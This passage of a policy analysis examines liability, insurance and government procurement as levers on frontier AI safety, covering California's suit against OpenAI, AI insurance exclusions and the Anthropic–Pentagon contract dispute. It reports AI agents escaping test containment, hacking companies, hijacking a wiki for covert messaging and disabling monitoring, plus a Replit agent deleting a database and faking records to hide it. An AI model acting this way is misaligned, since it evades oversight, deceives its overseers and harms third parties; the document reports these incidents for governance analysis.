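These counts are only illustrations. A court could instead count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, which might produce a much larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated largely by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

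Profits are harder to calculate because the test itself earned nothing, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's income to the allegedly unsafe way it developed its models. A court order could matter more than the money because a judge could require better containment and monitoring before OpenAI runs similar tests, though the order would not bind its competitors.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company has promised to keep working with the Attorney General.

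The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is common. They don't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a company that knows every lab struggles to control its agents has more reason to expect an escape. OpenAI's better defence may be that it took reasonable precautions and its agents got around them in a way nobody had anticipated. The evidence from May will affect how believable that defence is.

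### How EU officials found out

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

Whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but might not cover future ones. The think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI did not have to report it, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market and this was an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU.

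OpenAI has since filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The takeover happened in the spring, and Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, so a late report could itself be a breach.

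### Paying after the harm

California's general laws covered conduct that SB 53 missed, but the state didn't sue until four months after the break-in. The older laws had the advantage of not relying on legislators to predict how a model would misbehave. A ban on deceptive business practices can apply even if legislators never imagined agents organising themselves on a message board.

The suit gives other developers some reason to spend more on containment, but they can't tell how much is enough. No judge has decided how secure a test environment must be, and a settlement might leave that question open. A statute could set a standard before the next test. It could also require reports of near misses, which the general laws don't do. The state was able to sue largely because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. If the agents had attacked a target with poorer monitoring, the intrusion might have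 gone undetected for much longer.

The suit may also discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They would require reports on loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company can't avoid reporting a problem by never looking for it.

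## What insurers demand, exclude and cannot cover

An insurer can set its terms before anything goes wrong, whereas in a lawsuit like California's a court decides only afterwards what the developer should have done. In 1894, when new electrical equipment was causing fires, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test it. Electrical codes later required this kind of certification for some products.

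Insurers have asked frontier AI developers for little dangerous-capability testing. They mostly question businesses that use AI, and many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses altogether.

### How an insurer can influence a customer

An insurer's influence begins with the application form. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers ask a business that uses AI agents whether the agents deal with customers, whether they take actions or only recommend them, who manages their risks, and whether the business keeps records of tests and near misses. The lead author and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. Other co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and large insurers.

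The insurer can also make cover conditional on testing. A performance evaluation measures how often an agent fails in normal use, which helps the insurer estimate the probability of a claim. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how badly it can fail, which helps the insurer estimate how large a claim could be. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat these tests, for example every quarter, because agents and the methods for attacking them change from month to month.

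They propose a formula for turning the results into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

"Exposure" is how much the customer uses AI, "system" reflects the agent's design and safeguards, and "accumulation" accounts for the risk that one failure causes losses at many customers at once.

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 3 million conversations a year, one conversation in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $100,000. The expected loss is $300,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 1.5 because banking is a risky sector, adds 10% for accumulation and keeps a 10% profit margin, which gives a premium of $550,000. If the bank installs a safeguard and the insurer therefore applies a system factor of 0.8, the premium falls to $440,000. The bank then has reason to spend up to $110,000 a year on the safeguard.

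Other kinds of insurance already have discounts of this size. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security.

Insurance can make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard.

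### The spread of AI exclusions

An AI exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy that excludes losses arising from AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three such forms available in January 2026. Two of them, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property.

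*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG. In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part. The standard forms are narrower, but they still define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text or code. A bank or a frontier developer with such a policy would still be covered if a customer slipped on a wet floor, but the developer would lose cover for most of the harm its products could do.

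These filings let insurers exclude AI, but some may choose not to. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that don't mention AI but may still have to pay for losses it causes. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS, they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

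But silent cover is unreliable. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce AI cover by narrowing definitions, without adding a conspicuous exclusion. TechInformed reports that a market survey by the insurance broker Aon found insurers mainly changing their wording and offering a few selective products.

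A post-mortem of the July 2026 intrusion, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, a company may have no cover for what its own rogue agent does. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* also treats the intrusion as a warning to policyholders. The Insurance Services Office was drafting exclusions for AI agents before OpenAI admitted that the agents in the intrusion were its own.

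CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but the effect of exclusions on safety is more mixed. A company that loses cover has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them. But it also loses an insurer that might have asked about its tests and offered a discount for better ones. If the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, losing cover does little to make it more careful.

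### Who can buy affirmative cover, and what insurers test

Affirmative AI cover expressly insures named AI losses, usually with conditions. Businesses seem to want it. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries. More than 90% said they would value cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The researchers advise caution about the second figure.

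The available policies mostly cover ordinary business losses. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system performs worse. Armilla AI covers errors, false output and breaches of regulations, with limits of up to $25 million. AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million. AXA XL covers contaminated training data and liability under the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models.

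AIUC links its cover to testing most explicitly. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former executive of the evaluator METR (Fortune, 2025). To get cover, a customer must obtain certification under AIUC-1, the company's own standard for AI agents. To prevent false answers, for example, the standard calls for filters that check answers against the agent's sources, and for citations that users can see. Outside testers run standard evaluations every quarter, and the agent must reach set scores to keep its certificate.

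AIUC-1's testing requirements are more specific than those of SB 53, which lets developers choose their own tests and pass marks. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A business's customer-service agent could therefore pass every test without anyone checking whether its underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

No insurer publicly requires a frontier developer to test its models for misalignment, offensive cyber capability or the ability to help with CBRN weapons. Insurers mainly make demands of businesses that deploy AI, and those demands concern harm the businesses could do to their customers or themselves. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that affirmative cover concentrates on problems such as declining model performance,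 false output, copyright and deepfake fraud. The study relies on insurers' public descriptions, and the actual contracts may cover less.

Misalignment does come up on a small scale. Trout and colleagues list "alignment failures" among the common ways that agents go wrong. They cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's database after being told to change nothing, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. An insurer that might have to pay for a lost database has reason to test for such failures. It has much less reason to study whether a developer's next model could escape human control, because its customer would not pay for most of the resulting damage.

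Insurers may even try to exclude losses that start with the developer. Three developers supply over 80% of business use of frontier models, so a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least for now. The exclusion would protect insurers from claims they couldn't afford, but it would also remove their main financial reason to care how well the developer tested the model.

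Contracts between developers and their customers also limit what customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Suppose a company pays a developer $2 million a year and loses $40 million because of a faulty model. If the company's insurer excludes model failures, it can recover at most $2 million under the contract and must bear at least $38 million itself. Injured outsiders are not bound by the contract and could still sue the developer, but they would face the difficulties of proof described earlier.

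### What frontier developers can buy

OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. The figure comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The policy's conditions are not public, so they might include testing requirements.

The amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Anthropic is paying five times as much, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright dispute. Kevin Kalinich, who works on these risks at Aon, has said the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

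Low limits also reduce an insurer's incentive to support testing. In the earlier example, a developer's new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $300 million testing programme would halve that chance. A policy with a $300 million limit would cost the insurer $300,000 on average. Halving the risk would save the insurer $150,000, so it would have no reason to discount the premium by more than that. The developer would need to fund the remaining $299.85 million of the programme from other sources.

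OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to cover its own losses. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it is not independent of the developer, so it is unlikely to stop the developer from shortening an evaluation.

### Why a frontier catastrophe is so hard to insure

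Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to businesses' use of generative AI. According to its summary, the worst problems were the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry, meaning the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer.

The table applies the same criteria to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, which the Geneva Association did not assess. Examples include an outbreak of a pathogen that someone made with a model's help, or a large attack by a model that has escaped human control.

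| Criterion | What an insurer needs | A frontier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | A terrorist chooses when to attack, and a misaligned model may wait until nobody can stop it |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer can pay for | Hundreds of billions of dollars or more |
| Average loss | A moderate and fairly predictable cost per claim | No past cases to average, and an enormous range of outcomes |
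| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a probability | None so far |
| Information asymmetry | Knowledge close to the customer's own | The developer knows far more, especially about unreleased models |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers will pay | Great uncertainty pushes the price up, while a developer that couldn't pay the damages has little reason to buy |
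| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Known cover of $300 million would pay for a tiny fraction |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Compensating victims is acceptable, but protecting a reckless developer may not be |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Insurance can be lawful, but courts have not settled who would be liable |

The Geneva Association expects losses from ordinary business use of AI to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to learn from them. Those losses will not show insurers how likely a catastrophe is, and catastrophes themselves are too rare to average. Smaller incidents offer some evidence. Insurance Business reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 cases of misaligned behaviour by agents from all the major developers. An insurer could use these cases to learn how often agents break rules, but would still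 have to guess how often that might lead to a disaster.

Better testing could do most to reduce the information gap. If an independent evaluator had tested the model with its safeguards off, an insurer could rely on more than the developer's word. At present, some safeguards widen the gap, because developers restrict access to their most dangerous models and insurers can't easily examine them. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk", CSIS reports.

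But private insurers couldn't afford the largest losses even if evaluations were excellent. Trout and colleagues think these insurers could cover a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. They also expect insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI. The CBRN harms that developers test for most carefully are therefore among the hardest for private insurers to cover.

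### The case for a mutual insurer

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurance could be most useful for exactly these risks. He now works for AIUC, but he finished the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it. Trout thinks frontier developers are badly placed to judge their own risks because they are racing for market share, many are young and overconfident, and they would not have to pay for all the damage from a very large disaster. Each developer also gains from other companies' safety research and would suffer if a rival's accident turned the public against AI.

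An insurer that covered several AI developers would have different incentives from any one of them, because it could pay for a new safety test and benefit when all of them used it. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner who builds in brick protects the houses next door but gets no reward for it, whereas the insurer benefits from every house that doesn't burn.

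He would like developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each developer's premium would reflect its risk and how much AI it developed and deployed. No single company would control the board. If developers refused, the government could make them carry catastrophe insurance and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that such a mandate concentrate on catastrophes rather than routine claims, and that it bar developers from using captive insurers to satisfy it. Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on nuclear power.

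Trout's best evidence comes from the nuclear industry. By the 1970s, insurers there estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while the latest government report put it at one in every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right despite having very little data, so a lack of past disasters need not make an estimate worthless. But reactors change slowly over decades, so insurers could keep using what they had learned about them, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

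Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. They point to cyber insurance, where, according to CSIS's summary, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

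Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in). Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. The gap is encouraging, but businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Cyber insurers also had many claims to learn from over the roughly 20 years the market took to mature.

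The sceptics have the stronger case about today's market. An insurer with a $300 million limit and no access to unreleased models has neither the incentive nor the information to supervise a frontier developer. Trout largely agrees, so he wants governments to intervene, with measures that include transparency laws such as SB 53 and liability without proof of fault for some catastrophes. He also accepts that liability insurers sometimes find it more profitable to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Some cyber insurers, for example, have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

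The remaining disagreement is about whether a specialised insurer would do better. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence applies less here, because a mutual with only a few members wouldn't have to compete for their business by asking fewer questions. Trout says even sceptics accept that a dedicated, independent body can work. But a mutual for AI developers would have its own problems. Rivals would have to show it their secrets, and a board of their representatives might be lenient with all of them. A handful of members also can't spread a huge loss well. Trout concedes that pooling does little for such risks and relies instead on the insurer's incentive to prevent them.

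That incentive depends on how much the mutual would have to pay. If it covered the developer in the earlier example for $30 billion, halving the chance of disaster would save it $15 million, a hundred times as much as under the $300 million policy. If one new test halved the risk for five similar developers, the mutual would save about $75 million and could afford to spend a lot on developing the test. But it would have to cover a single developer for $600 billion before its saving matched the cost of a $300 million testing programme.

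### A federal backstop

No private insurer or mutual could provide that much, so several proposals involve the government. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, a promise that the government will pay for losses above a certain level. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power by themselves.

CSIS's version would have three layers. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would back both. CSIS takes these figures from Trout and colleagues and treats them as rough. Under Price-Anderson, nuclear operators finance the middle layer through charges after an accident. A similar rule for AI would give every developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, because Anthropic and Google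 could be charged for a disaster at OpenAI.

The law would need to define which events qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in claims because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024. An AI backstop could cause similar disputes over whether a model had failed, a criminal had misused it, or a customer had set it up badly.

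Nuclear power is also easier to insure in some respects, because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses have built frontier models into millions of processes. This is a serious obstacle to insuring everyone who uses AI, but it matters less for a scheme that covers only frontier developers, who are few and easy to identify.

CSIS would delay the backstop until there is better data on losses, and argues that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. That overlooks moral hazard, because a free guarantee could make developers less careful from the day it began, even if the government never paid a claim. Trout and colleagues make a related point about the current situation, in which everyone expects the government to help after a disaster and developers pay nothing for that protection. Congress could charge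 developers a premium and lower it for those that tested well, but the government would then have to judge the quality of their tests, which is the same difficulty that keeps private insurers away.

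## What government buyers require

The US government is a customer of AI developers, so it can ask them for test results without passing a law. But its purchasing rules mostly concern security, political bias, dependence on a single supplier, and the handling of government data. None of the main civilian rules requires a vendor to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, break into a network by itself or pursue aims that nobody intended.

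### Following one purchase

A purchasing condition starts as a clause in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. The vendor supplies evidence that it meets the condition, and the buyer decides whether to accept that evidence. If the vendor later breaks the condition, the buyer can stop paying or end the contract. If the buyer never checks the condition, the vendor only has to complete some paperwork.

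The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates bulk deals for federal agencies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies will get 40% off usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. An agency could use this deal to buy Claude to help decide claims for disability benefits.

The agency first has to plan the purchase under M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House budget office. In this memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to bring together staff from fields such as cybersecurity, privacy and law to list the risks. Agencies must also judge whether the planned use is "high-impact", a category from a companion memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A use is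 high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services.

Using AI for disability claims would count as high-impact, so the agency would have to assess the system's likely impact, let staff intervene and give claimants a way to appeal. It must also stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review.

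These duties depend on how the agency uses the model. An agency that used Claude only to draft press releases would probably avoid all of them, even though the model would be just as able to help someone make a pathogen.

Next comes the solicitation. M-26-04, a third memorandum, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the agency must ask the vendor for:

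- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report output that breaks the government's rules on accuracy and political neutrality.

Anthropic could meet the second request with the system card it already publishes. The agency would then receive the company's results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment without having asked for them. M-26-04 sets no minimum score in any of these areas, but a footnote allows agencies to use the documents more broadly when they compare offers, if the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could therefore choose to favour a vendor with better biological testing.

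An agency that wants more detail can ask about training, content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal one, including any safeguard added to satisfy the EU code or SB 53. The developer doesn't lose points for such a safeguard, but it may be unsure how a federal buyer will view it.

Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. For independent evaluations during the contract, M-25-22 requires it to use its own test data, which should resemble the real data and stay hidden from the vendor. Hiding the data is good practice because the vendor can't prepare the model for the questions. But if an agency used Claude to process disability claims, for example, the test would establish whether it handles them accurately, not whether it has dangerous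 capabilities. Agencies can also let vendors run the tests, if they monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04, too, for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

An official must then authorise the system to operate. This cybersecurity check covers whether the system protects federal information, but not whether the model could break into somebody else's network.

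### What happens after the agency has bought the model

GSA has written its own contract clause, which applies when the government buys a large language model that handles government data. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Vendors have 72 hours to report a material violation.

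Several terms of the GSA's AI acquisition policy for new contracts could support safety testing. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can also run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" and suspend use of the model at any time.

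"Safety" could include a set of questions about biological weapons. But the clause gives the government a right to test without requiring anyone to use it. An automated assessment is also a poor substitute for a laboratory trial or a careful search for misalignment. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, describes assessments of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That system would have its safeguards on, whereas the EU code calls for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards.

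The penalties also focus on subjects other than dangerous-capability testing. M-26-04 directs agencies to make its accuracy and neutrality requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. If Anthropic skipped a biological evaluation, an agency could not end the contract on comparable grounds unless it had written them into the contract.

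A vendor that loses a contract for cause may also have to pay for removing its system. GSA caps this payment at 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | CBRN, offensive cyber or misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for high-impact uses | Not required |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Data rights, privacy, freedom to change supplier, performance tests, security approval | Not required |
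| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Accuracy and political neutrality | Not required, though a system card may include results |
| GSA clause (October 2026) | Control of government data, factual accuracy, notice of weaker guardrails | Not required, though the government may run its own safety tests |

M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The GSA clause is also provisional, because the agency plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The budget office or GSA could add a testing requirement when revising these terms, without an act of Congress.

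### Defence, state and foreign buyers

The budget office's two purchasing memoranda do not bind agencies when they buy AI for national security systems, although M-26-04 encourages them to follow it where practicable. In the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025, Congress separately told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering dangers such as theft, tampering and poisoned training data. The framework overlaps with the EU code's rules against model theft. It gives vendors a reason to protect a model, but much less reason to measure what the model could do if misused.

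The act also called for a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and a committee to study AI more advanced than today's. The committee's work comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it does not require vendors to test for that risk.

California wrote purchasing rules for generative AI before it passed SB 53. Its 2024 guidelines require vendors to disclose generative AI in their offers and state departments to assess the risk of each planned use. As in the federal system, the assessment focuses on what could go wrong when the department uses the product. A department buying a translation tool would ask about errors and private data, but would have no obvious reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

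In Britain, a procurement note from February 2025 encourages public bodies to ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to provide the service. AISI does the country's dangerous-capability testing in cooperation with developers, separately from procurement.

The EU has optional model contract clauses for public buyers. They follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. European buyers have less need than American agencies to add their own dangerous-capability tests, because Article 55 of the Act already requires the developer to run them.

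### Testing agreements with the US government

The US government has specialists who test dangerous capabilities. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

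The agreements were voluntary, and none of the three memoranda makes them a condition of purchase, so an agency can buy a model that the centre has never tested. The arrangement also doesn't connect contracting officers with the specialists in another department who understand the tests. An officer who wanted a biological evaluation would have to work out what to request without their help.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a newer federal framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House completed it in August, weeks after rogue agents broke into several companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials had not released the text. Until they do, an agency can hardly cite the framework as a condition in a public solicitation.

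Contracts may still influence what companies agree to. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching safety ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". A company that hopes for future sales has reason to cooperate even if no clause requires it. But outsiders can't check a private understanding, and a developer doesn't know in advance which tests would satisfy the government or what it would lose by refusing them.

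Political control of the testers is another difficulty. CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the White House has also sought to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them. If the American review is slow, the British testers will have less time before release.

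In early December, the White House published commitments from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

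A company could keep the first promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December and then giving the auditor very little to examine. GSA could make that harder by asking vendors for the completed audit report before an agency places an order. GSA would also need to specify what the audit had to cover, or the company could send a report that covered only its record-keeping.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

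In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company later loosened its terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the court's opinion.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

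During the dispute, Trump also ordered all civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA published its draft clause on 6 March, the same day as the Pentagon's removal order. The draft would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies".

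That wording could have affected misuse safeguards unrelated to military use. The biology filter on Claude Fable is Anthropic's own policy, and no federal law requires it. If the filter had blocked a government scientist's request, the agency could have argued that Anthropic was breaking the contract. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it put filters at greater risk than refusals learned in training. The draft also required vendors to warn the government when they weakened certain guardrails, so a vendor that removed a filter to satisfy one paragraph might have had to report the change under another.

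GSA softened its proposed clause after companies objected. Its June draft limited the licence to what each contract needed, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also dropped the bar on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).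 Anthropic said it disagreed with the September ruling and was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected officials and the law, rather than a private supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Anthropic could reply that suppliers normally choose what they sell, and that current law may not yet deal with what AI makes possible. The case shows that a developer can lose a contract for keeping a restriction. It doesn't show that the Pentagon objects to dangerous-capability testing, because the two sides were arguing about permitted uses. There is no comparable public case of the federal government dropping a leading developer for testing too little.

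### How much leverage the contracts give

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In February 2026, at the height of the dispute, Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion. The contract was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of the company's revenue, which has grown a great deal since. This may help explain why Anthropic could afford to refuse.

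Sales to civilian agencies have brought in little money so far. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, presumably to win users. The 40% discount in the October deal suggests that the government still has the bargaining power to get a low price. But the deal has no minimum purchase, so it doesn't guarantee Anthropic any revenue that the government could threaten to take away.

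The Pentagon has more influence than its direct purchases suggest, because its restrictions also cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that these companies assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Suppose a contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, of which $1 million is for Pentagon projects. If running one AI system for Pentagon work and another for everything else is too much trouble, it may cancel the whole $10 million, even though the Pentagon's order only required it to cancel $1 million.

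Even without this wider effect, a contract that brings in a tiny share of a developer's revenue can be large compared with the cost of a test. If Anthropic made a 20% profit on $100 million of annual Pentagon sales, it would earn $20 million a year, five times the cost of the hypothetical $4 million test used earlier. A developer that cared only about money would run the test if the Pentagon refused to sign without it.

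Government buyers could use their existing contracts to make AI developers pay for some dangerous-capability testing. But an agency that handles disability claims has little reason to use its negotiating power to get a biological evaluation, because the results wouldn't help it decide claims. GSA is better placed to ask because it negotiates for many agencies, and CAISI could advise it on which tests to require and whether a vendor's evidence is good enough.

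## What compliance costs

A large developer releasing a flagship model under the EU code and SB 53 would pay roughly $2 million to $9 million in one-off compliance costs, counting only those that can be estimated. Filters that check every query add a continuing cost. The total is small compared with the cost of training such a model, and the developer would probably have spent much of it without any law.

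These figures are rough. A few are published estimates, but most are inferred from published wages, hours or team sizes, with assumptions to fill the gaps. Some costs, including security, remain unknown.

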